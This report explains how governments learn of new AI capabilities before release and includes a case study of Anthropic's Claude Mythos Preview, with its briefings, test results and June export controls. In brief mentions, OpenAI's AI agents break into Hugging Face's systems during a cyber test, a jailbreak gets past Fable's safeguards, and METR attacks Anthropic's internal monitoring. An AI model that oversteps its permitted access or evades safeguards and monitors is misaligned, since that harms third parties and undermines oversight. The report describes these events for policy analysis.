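# How governments can learn of new AI capabilities before release: information channels between policymakers and AI developers

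## What a capability surprise is and why developers know first

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Some of a new model's abilities concern governments directly, such as finding unknown flaws in the software hospitals use or guiding someone through work with a dangerous pathogen. Developers usually learn of such abilities weeks or months before any government does, and officials have often heard of them only through a public announcement or after an incident. Officials could learn of them sooner through testing agreements, legal duties to report, outside evaluators, company employees or intelligence agencies.

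A capability surprise happens when a model turns out to be able to do something consequential that the responsible officials had not expected or prepared for by that date. An official who expects an ability in 2028 and meets it in 2026 has been surprised. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) also require that the surprised party be a decision maker responsible for policy. Their narrower term, strategic technological surprise, covers only developments that invalidate core planning assumptions, alter a strategic domain and call for a major response. They acknowledge that this makes the label partly discretionary, because policymakers choose how to respond. A capability surprise can be much smaller, for example when a model leaves one cyber-defence agency a month behind.

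### Three kinds of surprise

Sometimes even the developer does not foresee a capability, because models learn their abilities in training and engineers have to test them to find out what they can do. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) collects cases in which AI progressed faster than informed people expected. The researchers who built MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, predicted that existing methods would not reach human level without new breakthroughs. Soon afterwards, minor changes to training and set-up raised scores far above even the most aggressive predictions that specialist forecasters had registered in a contest. An economics professor bet in early 2023 that no AI would reliably earn an A on his exam before 2029, and conceded three months later. These cases are only indirect evidence about developers, since they involve academics and forecasters rather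 than engineers with access to an unreleased model. Karnofsky also acknowledges that test scores can overstate a model's abilities.

OpenAI's model Astra is a more direct case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a post of 7 August, reports that evaluations "over the past few days" had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI first published the policy in December 2023, so it had long planned for such capabilities, but it learned only that week that they might have arrived. A reporting law could not have given officials the finding before the company had it, and only earlier and better testing, or better forecasting,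 helps with an unforeseen capability.

In other cases the developer knows about a capability and officials do not. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, while running a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI had not publicly named and has since deactivated, played a key role in the attack. A member of Congress could not have asked about that model by name. The remedy in such cases is a channel for getting the finding out of the company, which can be a contract, a legal duty or a person.

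Officials may also receive a warning and fail to understand or use it. Langan Riekhof and Lin list the usual reasons: the warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, something else was more urgent, or the possibility did not fit the official's agenda. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968, American analysts detected a Communist build-up in Vietnam but did not expect a major attack during the holiday. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, legal and cultural barriers kept intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from sharing fragments of information in time. More reporting from companies would not solve this problem and could make it worse, since the same few officials would have more to read. Governments instead need staff who can interpret a test result and plans made before the warning arrives. Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose an official devil's advocate who forces decision makers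 to consider the unlikely case. They want reviews after a surprise to ask why policymakers did not prepare, since reviews that look only for failures of warning do not hold policymakers accountable.

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in 2025, the news shocked the American policy community but, according to Langan Riekhof and Lin, not most AI researchers. The progress had been visible in academic papers, patents and commercial activity as it happened, but nobody had brought it to the right officials. Langan Riekhof and Lin blame too little regular contact between government and researchers, along with a failure of imagination. Observers assumed that competitive AI needed the most advanced chips, which US export controls restricted, while Chinese engineers tailored their software to the chips they had. This account calls for some caution, because signs are always easier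 to pick out once the outcome is known. Still, a reporting duty on American companies would not have warned officials about DeepSeek.

### Surprise in timing and in use

A technology's existence is often the least surprising thing about it. Langan Riekhof and Lin sort technological surprises by where in a technology's life they arise:

- Emergence: a breakthrough overturns accepted science, as the discovery of prions in 1982 overturned the view that infection requires DNA or RNA.
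- Timing: the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, at least five years earlier than US intelligence had estimated. The United States had built such bombs itself, so only the date was a shock.
- Novel use: hobbyists' camera drones became artillery spotters and grenade carriers in Ukraine.
- Diffusion: a known technology spreads faster or further than anyone planned for, as Facebook did when it went from a network for college students to a main source of news within a decade.
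- Later effects: consequences appear years afterwards, sometimes in another field, or when several technologies combine.

The paper suggests that the greatest risk now may be failing to anticipate how people will apply advances, more than failing to forecast particular ones. If so, this limits how much a developer's head start helps officials. A developer that tests a model for cyber attack capabilities before release can warn about their emergence and, at short notice, their timing. It has no such advantage in predicting what millions of users will do with the model, or how quickly criminals will adopt it. Police forces, banks and hospitals may well know more about those questions than the developer does.

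### Who knows what during a model's life

The developer's advantage is greatest in the months before release. A model normally passes through six stages, which overlap in practice.

| Stage | What happens | Who normally knows what the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from very large amounts of text and other data | A small group of staff, from early signs |
| Post-training | Further training turns the raw model into a usable assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests | The research teams |
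| Capability evaluation | Structured tests measure what the model can do, for example in cyber attack or biology | Test staff and executives; outside testers, including governments, if the developer grants pre-release access |
| Internal deployment | Employees use the model in the company's own work | Many employees; outsiders only if the company tells them |
| Limited release | Selected customers or partners get access | Those partners, plus anyone who reads what the developer publishes |
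| General release | Anyone can use the model, or download it if it is an open-weight model | Everyone, including users who find abilities the developer missed |

A developer may have several versions of a model at once. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before a limited release. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. An official who tests the version with safeguards learns how well it refuses harmful requests, but may learn little about what the model can do without safeguards.

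The order of events also varies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the Astra finding on 7 August, the day OpenAI published its post. The post described testing by government agencies as still to come and did not mention any earlier briefing of officials. OpenAI then delayed parts of the model's development and release, and confirmed the critical rating on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It planned to release Astra soon, with the most advanced cyber functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

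### Why outsiders cannot see for themselves

Economists speak of information asymmetry when one party knows much more than another. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) applies the term to internal deployment, which it defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Once a product is on the market, outsiders can learn about it without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers test it, and journalists and competitors write about it. Regulators have no such sources for a model used only internally, so they cannot reliably determine on their own which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Regulators therefore need information for oversight that they could get only through oversight. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, would let regulators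 demand a company's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator keeps inspectors on site at plants, and with drug development, where companies must submit trial plans and results before and during testing. The comparison has limits, since a drug stays the same during a trial, while a developer can modify an internal model continuously. Internal models may also have fewer restrictions and more access than the versions on sale, including permission to change company code or launch training runs.

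Developers have reasons for keeping quiet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that details of a model family or of computing use could reveal a training run to a competitor well before release. News that a company was shifting computing power towards its own research could also push rivals to do the same. The paper proposes high-level summaries for the public and fuller detail for regulators and trusted third parties. It also proposes that companies report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. The update trigger matters most, since 25 days separated OpenAI's first statement about Astra from its announcement of a coming release.

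The information gap between developers and governments may grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, and four expected public release. These are predictions from a small sample, and participants also named pressures against secrecy: the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. One thought that developers would keep their largest models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them.

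A company can be well ahead of the government in understanding its own model and still be wrong about it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether companies assess internal systems as thoroughly as the ones they release. Without thorough assessment, a company is more likely to discover a problem only after something fails. This discussion is openly speculative because outside evidence is lacking.

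Several bodies work on the gap between developers and governments:

- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, and went by the name CAISI until 2026.
- UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, is a government body that also tests frontier models, and both it and the American centre have had access to non-public versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues record.
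- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.
- METR is an independent non-profit organisation that evaluates models, and one of its staff recently spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.
- The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026 under his preferred name for AI, will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies and others and report to him and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

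### The pacing problem and lead time

Even with full information, governments would struggle to act quickly enough. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, call this the pacing problem: science and technology accelerate while the law fails to keep up. Marchant argues in his chapter that legislatures, agencies and courts have slowed down in recent decades. One of his examples is a US air-pollution statute that required the Environmental Protection Agency to update its ozone standard periodically. Congress nevertheless tied the law's compliance requirements to one particular standard and made no allowance for updates.

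In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland argues against letting the law wait until a product is nearly ready. Learning late causes delay and uncertainty, he says, and technologies become "locked in", so a better path may no longer be open by the time officials understand the choice. He writes that law benefits from "ample notice". The book predates large language models, and its authors were thinking of statutes that take years. With frontier AI, officials may get only weeks of notice, which is too little for new legislation, so they can do only what they already have the power and staff to do.

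Lead time measures that notice. It is the time between officials receiving usable information and the capability becoming widely available. "Usable" excludes a rumour that some company has something big; officials need enough detail to know which systems or people are at risk. Most of the interval is already spoken for:

spare time = lead time − (testing + triage + decision + action)

Testing means checking that the claim is true. Triage means judging how urgent it is and sending it to the office that can deal with it. Then someone with authority has to decide what to do, and the action, such as repairing vulnerable software across a country's hospitals, also takes time. Some of these steps can overlap, but if together they still take longer than the lead time, the capability will arrive before officials are ready, despite the warning.

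The developer influences both ends of the interval but fully controls neither. It can make the interval start earlier by reporting at the evaluation stage and end later by limiting the release, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cyber functions. But a rival may release an equally capable model in the meantime, or a thief may copy the weights. Harm can also come before any release, as it did at Hugging Face. The unnamed model in that case was never released, so a lead time measured to its release would have had no end point.

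## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: who was told, and when

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic warned US officials about it before announcing it in April 2026. The record needs to be read with some care, because much of it comes from officials and company staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and by June each side had reasons to make the other look careless.

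### What Anthropic knew, and when it spoke

Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic, the company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before making the model widely available to staff on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the program's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

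METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March. It estimated that the model had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported the figure only in May. By then, Anthropic had incorporated the findings of METR and Epoch AI, another outside tester, into its own risk assessment.

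It is harder to say when US officials first heard. The earliest dated report, Axios' *AI's looming cyber nightmare* (2026), appeared on 29 March, nine days before the announcement. Citing unnamed sources, it said Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune (2026), crediting Axios, wrote on 10 April that the warnings came "at least a month ago", which would mean about 10 March or earlier. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) cites an unnamed Anthropic official as saying that the briefings came before any external release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partner companies had already used the model "for several weeks" by 7 April. If the official counted that use as external release, the briefings probably took place by mid-March.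 But the official may have meant only the public launch, so 29 March is the safer date.

There is little doubt that some briefing took place. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed it on the record in mid-April. Anthropic says that it described both the offensive and the defensive uses of the model, and that the bodies it spoke to included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American banks, hospitals and utilities defend their networks, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

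In late March, an error in Anthropic's website software exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft post about Mythos that Fortune obtained. An official who missed the briefings could therefore have read the main claim in the press more than a week before the launch. The leak also makes it hard to attribute the government's later reaction to the private channel alone.

On 7 April Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it to the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. No law required Anthropic to limit access, and the company says its own safety policy did not either.

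### A government test of the claim

Officials who doubted Anthropic's claims could soon check them against a government source. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance of the network to full control of it, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

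UK AISI said it could not tell from this result whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks. Testers had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result is therefore evidence about small, weakly defended networks. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part before reaching the industrial equipment.

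In May UK AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished the corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10, according to the institute's statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. An official relying on the April report would have had outdated information, even though the model's name had not changed. Anthropic's head of Glasswing said that the May test used the version shipped at launch, so the April results must have come from an earlier one. UK AISI therefore probably had access before 7 April, which would fit the system card's mention of unnamed "government organizations" among the outside testers.

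OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts in the same round of tests, matching the early Mythos. Sceptics used comparisons like this to argue that Anthropic must have exaggerated. According to Epoch AI's summary of their case in June, they reasoned that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and its launch had caused no catastrophe. The comparison shows at least as clearly that Anthropic's lead was short, so any officials whose plans depended on one company's restraint had only weeks to act.

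### How officials and banks reacted

Financial authorities acted first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure they were defending their systems, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the executives were already in Washington for another event, which helps explain how quickly the meeting took place. Two weeks later, Bessent publicly called Mythos a breakthrough that would keep the United States ahead of China. The International Monetary Fund also warned about AI-enabled attacks, and Germany asked for access to the model.

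One senior White House official called the model a "red flashing light", and officials held calls around the clock for days, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026). On an April call, Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the main AI companies that attacks could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, explained the reaction in an interview with The Hill, reproduced by the blog spiegelstuff (2026). He said some officials had predicted the previous summer that AI progress would plateau, and had only now realised it had not.

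The agencies that could have used the model to look for flaws did not all get it.

- CAISI was testing the model by mid-April, according to press reports collected in The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign signals intelligence and sits within the Defense Department, was using it by 21 April. This comes from Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which names no source for it.
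- CISA had no access on 21 April, two unnamed sources told Axios, although Anthropic had briefed it before the launch. It got the model only in June, according to an official and a second person who spoke anonymously to Defense One (2026).
- The Treasury was still negotiating for access on 21 April, and the Energy Department wanted it too, with the electric grid in mind.
- In Congress, three committees held or requested briefings in the week after the announcement.

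CISA's two-month wait matters most, because security teams at power companies and banks look to CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. In June, the White House's national cyber director had still not told the agency how to use the model. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at other agencies also complained of a lack of guidance. Politics may not fully explain the delay. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce in the previous year, though Axios could not establish whether this had slowed the agency's request.

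### The Pentagon dispute

All this happened while the government was in court against Anthropic, the company that had warned it. In late February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the military use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that pressures defence contractors to cut ties with a company. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) compares the designation to treating Anthropic like a foreign adversary. The White House separately ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools over six months.

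Anthropic sued, and by 7 April a judge had blocked the designation while the case continued, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. But two lawsuits were still open in May, and press accounts continued to describe the company as a listed risk.

Anthropic kept briefing the government after the designation, but the dispute made officials reluctant to be seen acting on the company's warning. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) called the subject a "hot potato" and found several people unwilling to discuss it because of the litigation. Anthropic offered to help the government evaluate Mythos, but on launch day Platformer could not tell whether anyone had accepted. CAISI did test the model, despite the phase-out order. The centre also lost its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. He had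 worked at Anthropic, and White House officials objected to those ties, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Some officials also distrusted what they were told because it came from Anthropic. One accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in other agencies. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that people were wondering whether the company was the industry's "boy who cried wolf".

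White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026), citing people who had been briefed, reports that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute apart from the rest of the government's dealings with the company. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, kept defending the designation but called Mythos a "separate national security moment".

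### May: who may have the model, and who decides

Anthropic next wanted to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations. The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials opposed this on security grounds, and one source added that wider use would leave too little computing power for the government. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes a statement from Anthropic replying that computing power was not a constraint. The White House had no published procedure for approving a company's customer list, so its objection worked as an informal veto.

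In the first week of May, POLITICO reported on a broader plan, a 16-page draft executive order that included government review of the most capable models before release. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove their models safe first, "just like an FDA drug". Wiles backed away from the idea that evening. According to Raw Story, Sacks persuaded President Trump later in May to drop a planned order with extended government review, which angered Wiles and Bessent. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409, under which developers would share models with the government voluntarily.

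### The June restrictions

Two companies faced restrictions in June, and some summaries describe these imprecisely. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), for example, describes the administration as having banned worldwide access to Mythos. The written order was narrower than that, but its effect was just as broad.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It covered two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos with safeguards and had gone on public sale three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It did not require a shutdown for Americans, but Anthropic switched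 off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to comply at once. The directive did not cover Mythos Preview or the company's other models.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, known flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch.

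Officials speaking anonymously gave a longer account to the Washington Post, in an article that The Spokesman-Review republished as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*. They said they had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. They said Anthropic took days to name these organisations, one of which was a South Korean telecommunications company that the officials suspected of links to China. By their account, Amazon then reported a vulnerability in the new model, and the officials asked Trump to approve export controls. A person close to Anthropic, also speaking anonymously, disputed part of this account, saying that Anthropic had not withheld the telecommunications company's name and that officials first threatened controls on 12 June itself.

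One official also claimed that Anthropic had ignored the voluntary testing scheme in the new executive order. That charge is weak because the order gave officials 60 days to set up the scheme, and only ten had passed. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* (Paganini, 2026) instead links the shutdown to Senate testimony about the model breaching NSA systems. Neither Anthropic's statement nor the officials' account to the Post mentions this, so it should carry little weight. Paganini also reports, with better support, that the directive had no exception for close allies such as the United Kingdom and Australia, which lost access without warning.

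The second company was OpenAI, whose latest model the administration barred from public release over similar cyber risks, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins. They do not name a legal instrument, so this may have been a formal order or pressure that OpenAI accepted. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies, and that OpenAI's new model had a limited release the same day. By the end of the month, officials had lifted the restrictions on both companies.

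### Who was surprised, and by what

The White House's main problem was that officials could not use the warning they received. Anthropic had the model for perhaps two to five weeks after 24 February before officials knew of it, but the weeks they lost afterwards mattered more. They had not decided beforehand which agencies should get such a model, who would lead the response, or what they would ask of the developer. Judging by Ball's remark about the expected plateau, this may be because the news contradicted what some of them believed about AI.

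CISA is the clearest example. If its useful notice began with the briefings, it started by 29 March at the latest. By May, a rival model had matched the early version of Mythos on UK AISI's corporate attack test. This is only one test with ten attempts, but by that measure CISA's lead time ran out before it could try Mythos.

Most banks and allied governments learned what the developer already knew only from a leak or an announcement. Anthropic itself was partly surprised, since it had expected a strong model but discovered only in testing how strong it was at hacking. In June, officials were alarmed mostly by the customer list, along with a flaw that Amazon had found after release. A better capability evaluation in March would not have revealed either.

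### Handled well, or improvised?

Those who think the case went well point to Anthropic's conduct in the spring. The company held the model back, briefed the government and gave defenders a head start, which a Bloomberg editorial of 24 April called a "public-spirited process". Some results support this view. Mozilla used Mythos to fix more security bugs in its Firefox browser in April than in the previous 15 months combined. By Anthropic's own count, its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time it expanded the programme, though some of these may not have been repaired.

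Even so, the good result depended on one company's choices. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune he was struck by the reliance on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers thought Anthropic should have given the model to every defender.

The government's critics have the stronger case about what came next. Bailey, writing in May, described an administration "caught flat-footed" and partly blamed the Pentagon's designation, since a company can hardly keep officials well informed while they treat it as a threat. In June the government went from a voluntary scheme to export controls in ten days. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had praised Project Glasswing in April, said that Fable had got "the death penalty" for a speeding ticket. Officials would answer that Anthropic had lost track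 of who held a dangerous tool, and they had cause for concern if their account of the customer list is right. But that concern doesn't explain why they needed a measure that also cut off allies and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a developer's executives might now hesitate to tell the administration about dangerous biological capabilities in a model if no law required the developer to report them. OpenAI's public statement about Astra, made less than six weeks after the restrictions ended, is some evidence against this, but it concerned cyber capabilities that officials were already watching for.

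## What can be known before a release, and how far ahead

Anthropic found out how well Mythos Preview could hack only weeks before it announced the model. Evidence that some model would soon reach that level had existed for longer, but it was vaguer. Signs that appear years ahead usually provide little information about any particular skill, and tests of that skill usually come only weeks or days before release.

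### Compute plans

The earliest sign of future frontier models is the construction of the very large data centres needed to train them, which take years to plan, finance and connect to the grid. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the median expert expected the capacity of data centres of 100 megawatts or more to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030. The International Energy Agency's projection for the same date ranges from 62 to 108 gigawatts, so even the amount of computing power that will be available is uncertain.

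Computing power also predicts a model's general quality better than it predicts specific skills. Before training starts, developers can estimate how low the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) will be. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that individual abilities can appear suddenly during training, and extrapolation then fails to predict them. Test scores often follow simple formulas when researchers control the training conditions. In practice, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), post-training can shift scores substantially even when the main training run uses no more computing power, and scores vary widely among models trained with similar amounts. An official can learn from a company's chip orders roughly when a larger model may arrive, but not whether it will be good at hacking or biology.

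Governments that watch for large training budgets also miss capable models that are cheap to train. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites DeepSeek's V3, which by the company's own account cost about $5.6 million to train and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several tests.

### Trends in what models can do

Measured progress gives months of notice, sometimes years. UK AISI has a suite of short, self-contained hacking tasks, and it assigns each one a length, the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If horizons double every *d* months, then

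horizon after *t* months = horizon now × 2^(*t*/*d*)

UK AISI put *d* at 8 months in November 2025 but had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). An increase in the time horizon from 16 minutes to 8 hours is 30-fold, or about 4.9 doublings. That takes 39 months if horizons double every 8 months, and 23 months if they double every 4.7. An official who started from Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would have expected eight-hour tasks in late 2028 by the older estimate and in August 2027 by the newer one.

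UK AISI reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview had completed all six of the suite's longest tasks, each estimated to take over eight hours, on every attempt. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. UK AISI said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026) describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research, which worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. All these estimates show rapid growth, but they did not help anyone predict when the next jump would come. The UK government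 was surprised despite having its own testing institute and trend line. In May its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that cyber capabilities were advancing "much faster than we expected", according to an article republished by longform.social.

Trends can also serve the more modest purpose of setting an upper limit on near-term capabilities. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its time-horizon trend to estimate the most that OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months, then judged whether that would be enough to cause particular kinds of harm. Ordinary errors in the trend matter less for an upper limit, but a jump like the one in April could still exceed it.

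Forecasting is also difficult because the tests used to measure AI capabilities change. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones and became an audit of the evidence for such forecasts. It argues that a predicted date means little unless someone can test whether the milestone has arrived, past measurements are comparable, and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the test. For example, METR expanded its test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and its estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

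### The forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute asks domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) for predictions and later compares them with what happened. Its studies cover several kinds of capability:

- **Mathematics.** In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent, to what then happened: AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the average probabilities given to the actual results were 24.6 and 9.7 per cent.
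- **Virology questions.** Most participants in another survey thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.
- **Hard programming problems.** In late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 14 per cent for 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader's comment under the published results adds that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five.
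- **Long software tasks.** In spring 2026 the median expert expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR listed Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.
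- **Laboratory work.** The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of novices with AI help to complete three core virology-related tasks in a laboratory. The actual figure was 5.2 per cent.

The time-horizon forecast was close on the size of the increase but badly wrong on its timing. Forecasters had expected the increase to take until December, but the models made most of it in less than a month.

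The laboratory result is the important exception, because the forecasters expected too much of the AI. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the eight-week trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use AI models from summer 2025. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6 per cent finished the tasks, and AI access made no statistically significant difference. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that virologists made the largest error, with a median forecast that 40 per cent of the group with AI would finish. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent.

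By April 2025 a model could answer questions about failed experiments as well as leading virologists could, but in a trial that summer, similar models gave untrained people no measurable help in doing the experiments. A high test score can therefore come well before the harm that officials care about. The trial offers little reassurance, though, because the models it tested are now more than a year old.

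Some forecasters have done better on benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) reviews its survey for 2025, whose leaderboard ranked 413 people. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, although scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than predicted. It underestimated how much AI companies' revenue would grow. The participants were self-selected, and their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so they probably expected faster progress than most officials or academics did.

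Governments may be able to start forecasting without elaborate panels. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. Their combined forecasts were considerably more accurate, but still did not beat it. The comparison covers 38 questions, many of them about subjects such as energy and weapons, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the algorithm's success partly to the fact that many of the quantities being forecast change slowly. Still, a trend line is easy to produce and is a sensible first check on anyone's opinion.

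### Checkpoints during training

Once training starts, the developer can test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. This will often give weeks or a few months of notice, depending on how long the training run and post-training take. Outsiders can't access checkpoints unless the developer lets them.

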